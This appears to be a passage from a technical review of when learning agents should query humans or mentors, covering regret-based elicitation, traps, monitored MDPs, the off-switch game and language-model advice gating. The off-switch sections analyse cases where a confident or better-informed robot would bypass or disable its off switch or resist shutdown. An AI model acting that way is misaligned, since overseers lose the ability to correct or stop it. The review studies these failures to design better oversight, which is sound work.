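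Siniscalchi (2009) defends the refusal in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replying to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that rejecting free information can result from basic trade-offs that arise when probabilities are unknown. This is easier to accept in the coin example, where hearing "agree" turns a bet on heads into a bet on E. An agent that won't bet on an event it knows nothing about is consistent in refusing that bet too. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, take an intermediate position, preferring decision theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over those that require it to. For example, a rule might permit any action that is best under at least one probability in the set. After the news, this rule permits both taking and refusing the bet, so the agent has no firm reason to avoid listening.

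The practical lesson for designers is fairly narrow, because the harm comes from news that links a well-understood question to a poorly understood one. A direct answer to the question at hand doesn't do this, and most work on queries for cautious agents assumes direct answers.

### Questions that reduce the worst regret

Often only a user knows what an agent's rewards should be. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the agent knows how its MDP works but has only an upper and a lower bound for each reward. Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is then r·f, the sum of each reward multiplied by its f(s, a), and the minimax regret is

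min_f max_r max_g (r·g − r·f).

This describes a game. The agent picks a policy f, and an imaginary adversary then picks rewards r within the bounds, and a rival policy g, to make the agent's regret as large as possible. The agent uses the solution to choose its next question:

1. It computes its own policy f and the adversary's policy g.
2. For each state and action, it multiplies the gap between the two bounds by f(s, a) or g(s, a), whichever is larger.
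3. It picks the state and action with the highest result.
4. It asks whether that reward is above the midpoint of its bounds. Either answer halves the gap.

The agent repeats this until the minimax regret is acceptably low. If the regret is 2, no other policy's return could exceed that of the agent's policy by more than 2, whatever the true rewards are. This gives the agent a principled point to stop asking, which information-directed reward learning lacks.

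Regan and Boutilier tested the rule on 20 random MDPs with 50 rewards each. On average, the agent had a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions. It had a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50, but needed the rest to prove it. When the agent instead always asked about the reward with the widest bounds, its regret fell more slowly, even though it learned far more about the rewards. This simpler rule cut the total width of the bounds to 15.6% of its original value, while the regret-based rule left 67.8%. Under the regret-based rule, the agent asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones.

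They also tried agents that used maximin to choose policies and to direct their questions. A maximin agent with separate bounds on each reward plans as if every reward were at its lower bound, so it never chooses an action for its possible upside. The minimax-regret agent had much lower true regret. Its questions were also more informative, so except at the very beginning it had the better worst-case return, which is what maximin is supposed to maximise. In a simulation of two servers that share computing resources, with 900 rewards, the minimax-regret agent's regret was almost zero after 200 questions. It asked about only 12% of the rewards, compared with just over 68% for the maximin agent.

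The simulated users always answered correctly. Computing the exact minimax regret was feasible only for small MDPs, although an approximation worked well. The selection rule also has a flaw that random MDPs may not expose. In Late Fork, f and g both pass through the unavoidable states, so the rule would select queries about the rewards there. It might even select them first, since discounting gives earlier visits more weight. Weighting each gap by the difference between f and g would avoid these wasted queries.

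### Asking which side effects are acceptable

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that acts with strict caution and uses minimax regret to choose what to ask. In the paper's example, the agent has to switch something off on the far side of a building. The fastest route would dirty a carpet, and others involve opening a door or moving boxes that might contain fragile things. The agent knows that it may change some features of its surroundings and must not change others, but the user hasn't mentioned the rest. It treats every unmentioned feature as off limits until the user gives permission.

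The agent first works out which questions could matter. It plans as if it were allowed to change every feature, notes which ones the best plan changes, then plans again with combinations of those forbidden, until no new features appear. Zhang and colleagues prove that this finds every feature that an optimal plan would change under some set of permissions, so the agent need not ask about anything else, such as a door that no optimal plan would open.

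The agent may then ask one query about k features. A query's regret is the largest amount by which another query about k features could have outperformed it under any possible set of true permissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route the agent already knows to be safe returns 0, the carpet route returns 10, a route through the door returns 6, and a shorter route that needs both the door and a box returns 8.

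| Features in the query | Worst regret | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 6 | only the door is allowed |
| Door | 10 | only the carpet is allowed |
| Box | 10 | only the carpet is allowed |
| Carpet and door | 2 | the door and box are allowed |
| Carpet and box | 8 | the door and box are allowed |
| Door and box | 10 | only the carpet is allowed |

The agent asks about the carpet if a query can cover only one feature, and about both the carpet and the door if it can cover two. Permission to move the box would not help the agent on its own.

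Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found a query that minimized worst-case regret, as an exhaustive search did, but in less time. They compared it with a greedy heuristic that keeps adding the features needed for whichever plan would currently cause the most regret. The heuristic did nearly as well when the query covered few features, and every method did well when the query covered almost all of them. The new algorithm's advantage was largest when the query covered four features and ten mattered. It also had lower expected regret than the heuristic when the user granted each permission at random, unless the chance of permission was very high or very low.

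In another test, the agent could also ask whether it was allowed to open a door if it closed it afterward. The greedy heuristic used two questions on the same door to try to get permission to leave it open. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so the new algorithm asked about the door once and used its other question on the carpet.

An inaccurate calculation of regret can't make this agent unsafe, because the agent changes only the features it has permission to change. At worst, a badly chosen query doesn't help. This assumes that the user answers correctly and that the agent has a safe route to start with, which the experiments guaranteed by leaving one path free of carpets. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, removes the second assumption. Its agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe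 policy or proves that none exists.

### Rewards that no query can reveal

Sometimes an agent can't get an answer at all. A supervisor may never work evenings, or a sensor may not cover part of a building. The rewards in these cases still count, but the agent never sees them. Monitored MDPs, which Simone Parisi and others introduced in 2024, cover such cases by adding a second process, the monitor, to the environment. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and in each step it shows the agent either the true reward or a blank. Giving up some reward for each observation is a special case in which the agent has an "ask" action with a negative monitor reward. In general, the agent may need a sequence of actions, such as walking to a button and pressing it, before it sees any rewards.

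*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent at one end and a large coin at the other. The agent sees what the coins are worth only after it pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent never accepts a penalty to see a reward, so it never pushes the button and keeps taking the nearer coin. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can discover this only by pushing it first.

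Their algorithm therefore uses counts of past trials, rather than optimism, to decide when to explore. At each step t, it finds the state-action pair it has tried least often and counts those trials as N. If log t / N is above a threshold, it moves toward that state to try that action. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best. With a threshold of 1, it explores at step 1,000 if any pair has fewer than seven trials, and at step one million if any has fewer than 14. Because this minimum grows so slowly, it explores less and less often. Parisi and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy if the agent can eventually observe every reward.

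If even one reward stays hidden forever, no algorithm can guarantee an optimal policy. In the extreme case, the agent can never observe any reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a monitored MDP hopeless, as in partial monitoring. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) set a more modest goal. The agent should do as well as possible, assuming that every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value. They call such a policy minimax-optimal, though in this report's terms it is maximin.

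An agent can't tell at first whether a reward is unobservable or just hard to observe. If it is optimistic about rewards it hasn't seen, it keeps pursuing the unobservable ones forever, but if it is pessimistic from the start, it avoids places where a few more tries would have revealed a good reward. The Monitored MBIE-EB algorithm handles this by alternating between two kinds of episode.

In an "observe" episode, the agent ignores its task and tries to see rewards it has never seen. After N failed attempts at an action, it calculates the highest plausible chance that another attempt would reveal the reward:

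1 − e^(−β/N),

where β sets how persistent it is. With β = 5, this chance is 39% after ten failures, 4.9% after a hundred and 0.5% after a thousand, so the agent gradually loses interest. In an "optimize" episode, it pursues its task and gives every reward it has never seen the lowest possible value. It remains optimistic about everything else it is still learning, including how its actions change the state. In the theoretical version, all the observe episodes come first, so the agent explores and then hedges. In practice, Kazemipour and colleagues mix the two and let the number of observe episodes grow with the logarithm of the total.

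They prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal return on all but a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, that number is of order

S·k·H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ),

for S states, k actions, episodes of at most H steps and a discount factor γ. The remaining term, ρ, is the lowest probability with which the monitor reveals any reward that it reveals at all. If ρ halves, the limit doubles, and they show in a simpler bandit setting that no algorithm can do much better in this respect. The limit itself is far too high to be of practical use. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, the term (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies it by ten billion.

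The algorithm did much better in practice. In a small grid called Bottleneck, the agent had to reach a treasure worth 1 and avoid both a snake worth −10 and several cells whose rewards it could never see. It could observe other rewards only with the monitor on, which carried a penalty of 0.2 per step. The algorithm learned the minimax-optimal policy even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, although this took much longer. If it knew beforehand how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps. The earlier algorithm by Parisi and colleagues kept visiting the hidden cells because nothing corrected its random first guesses about them, though it could learn to avoid them if those guesses were pessimistic. Across 48 benchmarks, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

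These environments were all small enough for the agent to count its visits to every state, and Kazemipour and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for each one. Bottleneck also favoured pessimism, because its hidden cells did have a reward of −10. If one of them had contained a treasure, the agent would still have avoided it, and no further experience could have corrected the mistake. An agent using minimax regret would sometimes take the chance. If it had to choose between gold worth 0.1 and a hidden cell worth anything from −0.5 to 1, its worst regret would be 0.9 for the gold and 0.6 for the cell, so it would choose the cell every time and never find out whether it was right.

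## When should an agent ask because a mistake cannot be undone?

Regret guarantees that depend on trying every action fail when the environment contains traps. A trap is a state that permanently lowers the return the agent can achieve.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. In one world, action a pays 1 per round, and a single use of action b leads to a state that pays 0 forever. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. The worlds look identical until the agent acts. If the agent chooses a first with probability p, then over T rounds it expects to lose (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. Over 1,000 rounds, every learner therefore expects to lose at least 500 in one of the worlds. The first action reveals which world the agent is in, but if that action was wrong, the agent can no longer use the knowledge.

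Besides resetting the agent, researchers can avoid the problem by defining regret so that each episode starts from the agent's current state. An agent in a trap then has little further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees for this kind of regret typically explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

One expert query solves the example, because the mentor's action shows which world the agent is in. At even odds, that answer is worth T/2. In case A of the earlier example, a trial lost little reward, which capped the value of an answer. Here a wrong trial loses more reward the longer the horizon is, so the value of asking has no such cap.

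### Payoffs as chances of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues built their 2024 model around catastrophe, which they define as any harm that nobody can repair. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in the current round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe.

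An agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances in each round, so it can be very low even when the average loss per round is small. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, and each mistake carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. Its average loss is only 0.0005 per round, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.6%.

Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the horizon grows, while the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor also approaches zero. The mentor's policy is fixed and may be imperfect. If the mentor would almost certainly cause a catastrophe too, low regret does not make the agent safe, and they suggest that it may be better not to build the system.

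The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality people observe whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It has to learn from the mentor's answers alone, so it needs some way to apply an answer to other inputs. The paper assumes what it calls local generalization:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here μ(x, y) is the payoff of action y on input x, π is the mentor's policy, and L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. If the mentor acted safely on a similar input x′, the same action is nearly as safe on x.

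### Why this is not enough

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks can be almost certain to fail. The proof by Plaut and colleagues divides the inputs into many small sections and independently chooses which of two actions is correct in each, so the agent learns nothing about the others from an answer in one section. Local generalization keeps the wrong action from being very dangerous, but the small risks add up.

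For example, let L be 1, let the inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the agent ask at most 1,000 times in a million rounds. With 10,000 sections, at least 9,000 contain no query. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, yet the agent's chance of avoiding such harm for all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knows the right action for every section always avoids it.

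The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of rounds. If there were fewer than 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about every one, and if there were a million, each mistake would do so little harm that an agent that always guessed would still have an 88% chance of getting through. If the number of queries grows more slowly than T, some number of sections in between always works, so the worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value.

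This construction needs a mentor whose policy could follow any pattern. Plaut and colleagues obtain a guarantee when the mentor's policy comes from a known class that an ordinary learner could learn if catastrophes were impossible. They measure whether a class is learnable in two ways. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case, when an adversary picks every input. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. A finite VC dimension is a weaker requirement. For instance, the class of policies that hide a message whenever some score exceeds a cutoff has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. If only the VC dimension is finite, the guarantee also requires that the adversary can't concentrate the inputs too narrowly.

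### Asking in unfamiliar states

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a rule about distance. The learner is a version of Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. In each round:

1. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor and uses the answer to update the weights.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy according to the weights and sees what action that policy proposes.
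3. It looks for the most similar earlier input on which a query under this distance rule showed the mentor taking the proposed action.
4. If that input is too far away, or there is none, the agent asks. If it is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be. Suppose L is 1 and the agent acts alone only within 0.001 of a suitable earlier answer, so that a mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk. An agent that simply copied the nearest answer could make a mistake in each of 10,000 rounds, and the risks could add up to 10, which guarantees nothing. An agent that used Hedge alone might make only 20 mistakes, but any of them could be fatal. With both, the total risk is at most 0.02. (The numbers are invented.)

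The agent needs many queries to act this safely. If inputs have one feature that ranges from 0 to 1, covering the range at a spacing of 0.001 takes about 1,000 answers per action. With two features, it takes about a million. For n features, Plaut and colleagues prove that regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) while the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. With one feature, the rates are T^(−1/3) for regret and T^(5/6) for queries.

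When regret is a sum of payoffs, the same algorithm's total regret also approaches zero, whereas for an ordinary learner only the average regret does. The agent therefore does better by a factor of T, even though it gets feedback only when it asks.

### Traps in a Markov decision process

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing else. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can, given a mentor and similar assumptions. The number of states can be infinite, so the agent may never see the same state twice.

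They define regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, its regret includes all the reward it loses afterwards.

Their proof has three steps, each of which converts one kind of algorithm into another:

1. An ordinary learner that receives the mentor's answer in every round becomes one that asks in a random k of the T rounds, on average. Its regret bound rises by a factor of at most T/k.
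2. Adding the distance rule to this learner makes it avoid catastrophe.
3. Any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier model also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP, without modification.

Avoiding catastrophe in one particular MDP doesn't ensure a high reward there, so the third step requires an algorithm that succeeds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One such function treats any departure from the mentor's likely course of states as the catastrophe. After a departure the agent can lose at most 1 per round, so its regret is at most about T times the total risk of departing. If that risk is 0.1% over a million rounds, the expected loss is at most about 1,000.

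In the final result, regret and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows this rate divided by the horizon T, again without constants and logarithms, so each entry applies to both the average regret per round and the share of rounds with a query.

| Features (n) | 1 million rounds | 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

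With ten features, halving the share of queries requires a horizon about four million times as long. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely better than linear when there are many features and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of the distance between states, a fully visible state and a policy class known in advance. They suggest that existing data on the mentor's behaviour could greatly reduce the number of queries, since their agent starts with no such data and learns only by asking.

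### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use beliefs about the world instead of distances between states. Their agent has a prior over a countable set of world-models, which must include the true one. It adds models to a shortlist in order of posterior probability until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then applies maximin to the shortlist, choosing the policy with the best worst-case return among those models.

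To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the return that mentor would get in that world. It asks if that return exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random amount. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. If the sampled mentor would get 0.9 and the agent's worst case is 0.4, the agent has a 25% chance of asking. Once its worst case has risen to 0.8, the chance is 5%. The agent also asks whenever its worst-case return is zero.

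Unlike the maximin software in the previous section, this agent asks, because Cohen and Hutter apply the worst case only to the agent's own plans. They evaluate the mentor in a world drawn at random, so even a very pessimistic agent can find asking attractive.

They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking approaches zero. These results hold only in the limit, so the proof gives no number of queries after which the agent is good enough. No general regret bound is possible in worlds with traps.

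Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that is simple enough to compute, there is a false world-model that makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Observations made before E can't provide evidence against this false model. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, causing E has a worst-case return of zero. The agent then chooses something else or, if all its options look equally bad, asks. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

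The probability that the agent ever causes E without the mentor is at most (1 − β)/w_E, where w_E is the prior probability of the false model. If w_E is one in 100,000 and the designers accept a 1% risk, β has to be at least 99.99999%. They can use a lower β if they let the mentor act alone for a while first, because the evidence raises the probability of both the true model and the false one.

The same argument applies to beneficial events, so a very pessimistic agent also avoids harmless innovations. It can still outperform its mentor with familiar actions. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more often than the mentor does. However, Cohen and Hutter's agent is idealised, and nobody could run it except with very simple sets of world-models.

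### Delegating only what might be unsafe

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor act in its place and then see what the advisor did. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. The advisor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε.

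The agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and follows the best policy for it, much as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. In the example with two actions, the advisor takes only a under one hypothesis and only b under the other. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates, sees the advisor take a, and rules out the second hypothesis, after which it needs no further help.

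An advisor doesn't have to be very good to be useful. If there are no traps, even an advisor that acts at random satisfies both conditions. An agent that always delegated to it would never improve, but Kosoy's agent still approaches the optimal return.

Kosoy proves that the number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, and that regret grows as its three-quarter power. The fourth root of an effective horizon of 10,000 is 10. But the constants are large and increase steeply with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an ε of 0.1, the regret bound is uninformative until the effective horizon exceeds about 28 million, even if the paper's one unspecified constant is only 1.

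| Approach | Assumption about the mentor | What the agent needs beforehand | Performance | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | fixed policy from a learnable class, possibly imperfect | the class, and a measure of distance between states | approaches the mentor's | order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Cohen and Hutter | fixed policy that the agent considers possible; must not cause the catastrophe | a prior that includes the true world | at least the mentor's, in the limit | probability approaches zero, no known rate |
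| Kosoy | avoids all traps and sometimes acts optimally | a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | approaches the optimum | order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |

Kosoy's agent asks least often, but only because it starts with a short list of possibilities that includes the true one. In all three cases somebody has to give the agent, either beforehand or by answering its queries, the knowledge it can't safely gather for itself.

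### Deferring as a purchase of information

None of these agents calculates what a particular answer is worth. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simpler situation in which the agent can. A robot's goal is to maximise value for a human, but it doesn't know the value, U, of an action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

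A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and otherwise uses the switch. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], and without the human the robot can get at most max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) about U, because the human's decision reveals whether U is positive, which is all the robot needs to know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to Good's theorem on free information. If deferring reduces the payoff by c, perhaps because it takes up the human's time, the robot should defer only if Δ is greater than c.

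Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the action is worth 5 with probability 90% and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2.5 on average and waiting is worth 4.5, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as 2 to let the human decide. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the earlier knowledge gradient formula gives Δ, with d as the distance between the expected value and zero. For an expected value of 2.5, deferring is worth 1.9 if the standard deviation is 7.5 but only 0.2 if it is 2.5.

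### Human error

The switch is useful only because the human's decision depends on U. If she pressed it at random with probability one half, waiting would be worth 1.25, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a lightning strike, which provides no information about whether the action was good.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to two probabilities, one that the human acts rationally and one that the action is better than switching off. In the numerical example, if the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring to her is 2 − 6.5e. This value is 1.35 at an error rate of 10% and zero at 31%. If deferring also reduces the payoff by 1, the robot should stop deferring when her error rate reaches 15%.

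The value of deferring also depends on which mistakes the human makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who mostly errs when little is at stake. She allows an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how unreliable she is and e here is the base of natural logarithms. At β = 5, she wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one less than 2% of the time, and deferring is still worth 0.75. If she made both mistakes 27% of the time, deferring would be worth only 0.25.

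The paper argues that a toddler alone in a self-driving car, for example, shouldn't have an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler couldn't judge whether something was wrong.

### A confident robot that is mistaken

A serious objection is that Δ depends on the robot's beliefs. If the robot is confident but wrong, it will calculate that an answer is worth almost nothing when it most needs one. The next table keeps the payoffs at 5 and −20 and varies the probability the robot assigns to the action being harmful.

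| Robot's probability of harm | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Value of deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4.75 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | −0.25 |

If deferring to a perfect human carries a penalty of 0.5, a robot that estimates the risk at 1% acts without asking. If the true risk is 10%, it gives up an expected gain of 1.5 each time. With a slightly fallible human, this robot would prefer to bypass the switch even if deferring carried no penalty.

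The original theorem shows that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human when deferring has no cost, however confident the robot is. But the incentive to defer can be so small that a slight cost or error rate outweighs it, so the theorem doesn't resolve the objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty will defer only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot must be uncertain to keep deferring to a human of limited rationality, and concludes that developers shouldn't build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

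Greater uncertainty isn't always better, though. If the risk really is 1%, a robot with a fallible supervisor is right to act at once. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses work by Smitha Milli and others that makes the similar point that an agent with a good model of what people want can serve them better than one that always obeys. Whether the robot should defer therefore depends on whether its confidence is justified, which the formula for Δ assumes.

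*The Veto Variable* also points out that deference depends on what other sources of information are available. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might prefer to disable its switch, find out for itself, and then decide. The value of the information in the human's answer is therefore only what it adds to everything else the robot could learn.

The distance rule of Plaut and colleagues makes the decision to ask less dependent on the agent's estimate of the stakes, because the agent asks about unfamiliar inputs even when it is confident. But the agent will also ask when the answer is worth very little, and a poor measure of similarity can make a dangerous input look familiar. Pessimism gives limited protection because it still depends on the agent's estimate of the risk. An agent that puts the risk of harm at 1% would ignore it at a β of 95% and take it into account at 99.5%.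 If it put the risk at one in a million, neither setting would help.

### When the human knows less than the agent

The off-switch game assumes that the human can judge the proposed action. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead an agent to resist being switched off even when it shares the human's goals.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a case in which asking fails for this reason. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The action is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so by her estimate its expected value is 49.

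Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot doesn't know the operator's preferences and assigns a 50% chance that she is the type for whom knocking over the stack would be a loss of 840. If she would stop the robot when asked, asking would save 420 on average, well above the penalty. In that case, the robot should ask whenever it puts the chance that she is this type above 100/840, or about 12%. But if she treats the request as routine, she still expects a gain of 49 and lets the robot proceed. The robot predicts this, doesn't ask, and knocks over the stack.

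The failure disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The operator then knows from the request that there is a hazard, and she stops the robot. Tong shows that she can also learn what a request means over repeated rounds, from the outcomes she sees and the robot's earlier requests. But her response to a request improves only in the following round, so they need to agree on its meaning beforehand if the first accident could be irreversible.

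The agents with mentors avoid part of this problem because the mentor chooses an action herself instead of judging the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if we could trust her never to carry it out. For example, she might approve the robot's plan for the shelf although she would never have thought of it.

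## Do value-of-information rules work with language models and human users?

In recent experiments with language models, agents that estimate the value of a question before asking it have clearly done better than agents that always ask, but only sometimes better than a simple rule tuned to the same task. Researchers have tested this approach on learning agents that ask a language model for advice and on language-model assistants that ask users what they meant. The main difficulty is that the agent has to predict the answer before asking, and there is no exact formula for doing so when the answer is free text.

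### Paying a language model for advice

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that is still learning a task and can buy a suggestion for its next action. Before each decision, the agent takes these steps:

1. It works out what it would do without asking, which may mean reusing an earlier suggestion.
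2. It predicts what the language model might reply and how likely each reply is, including a reply that it can't interpret.
3. For each possible reply, it works out what it would actually do next and what return it would then expect.
4. It averages these returns and subtracts the return it expects without asking. The difference is the estimated value of the query.
5. It subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the result is at least the price and it has queries left in its budget.

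Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects a return of 0.30 from its own action. There is a 50% chance that the language model will suggest an action worth 0.40, and any other reply would leave the agent's decision unchanged. The query's estimated value is 0.05. Subtracting a margin of 0.02 gives a lower bound of 0.03, so the agent asks if the penalty for a query is 0.01 but not if it is 0.04.

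The agent follows a suggestion it requested only if it rates the suggested action at least as highly as its own choice and the action passes a safety check. The check requires the lower end of the action's plausible range to be within a set tolerance of the highest upper end of any action's range. Step 3 applies the same tests to predicted replies, so the agent doesn't ask for suggestions it expects to reject.

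### An answer or only a suggestion

Shihab and colleagues distinguish the value of information from the value of advice. An informative reply changes the agent's beliefs about its environment. If the agent has a model of how likely each reply is in each possible environment, it can update by Bayes' rule, and the query has a value of information in the usual sense (the EVSI). Other replies only propose an action and leave the agent's estimate of each action's value unchanged. For example, a reliable moderator's verdict that a phrase is an insult lowers the estimated value of showing it, while a suggestion to hide the phrase behind a warning may just add an option that was missing from the software's list.

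A mere proposal can improve the agent's expected return only when the agent isn't already taking the action it would rate highest, perhaps because it has too many actions to compare or is choosing partly at random to explore.

The distinction also affects the calculated value of asking. In a small test problem with known answer probabilities, one estimator predicted the replies but did not update the agent's beliefs after them. It therefore gave asking no value, so the agent never asked and earned 0.457. Agents that made 12 queries earned 0.566 if they treated the replies as proposals and 0.620 if they updated their beliefs, though the two uncertainty intervals overlap. Nobody knows how likely a language model is to write a given text in each possible environment, so Shihab and colleagues treated its replies as proposals in their main experiments.

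### What the advice was worth in practice

The main experiments used BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows written instructions. In GoToObj, the agent must walk to a given object, and in GoToLocal the room also contains other objects. The advisors were two small language models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each run lasted 60 episodes, with at most 60 calls per episode. Shihab and colleagues repeated each run with 20 random seeds. The table gives the results with the smaller advisor.

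| Rule for asking | GoToObj: return | GoToObj: calls | GoToLocal: return | GoToLocal: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Estimated value exceeds price, no margin | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| The same, with a calibrated margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |
| The same, with a formally guaranteed margin | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |

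On GoToObj, the rule with the calibrated margin outperformed never asking by 0.029 ± 0.016 when it used the smaller advisor and by 0.030 ± 0.015 when it used the larger one. It made 75 and 82 calls respectively, little more than one per episode, compared with about 3,400 for always asking. Agents that always asked did worse than agents that never asked, because the advisor's poor suggestions kept overriding an improving policy.

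On GoToLocal, the rule had no measurable benefit with either advisor. It still made about 60 calls, so it failed to detect that the advice wasn't helping. Across both tasks, the average gain was 0.011 ± 0.015, which is consistent with no gain.

Even on GoToObj, the rule's timing may not have been especially good. Shihab and colleagues gave other agents the same number of calls but made them use the calls as early as possible. The value-of-advice rule beat this schedule by 0.010 ± 0.018 with the smaller advisor and 0.009 ± 0.017 with the larger one, so neither lead was distinguishable from zero. It reliably beat calls at random times only with the smaller advisor. The early schedule also did better than never asking, so the gain seems to have come from getting a few suggestions rather than from timing them well. In a longer run of 500 episodes, the rule's lead over never asking shrank to 0.016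 ± 0.022.

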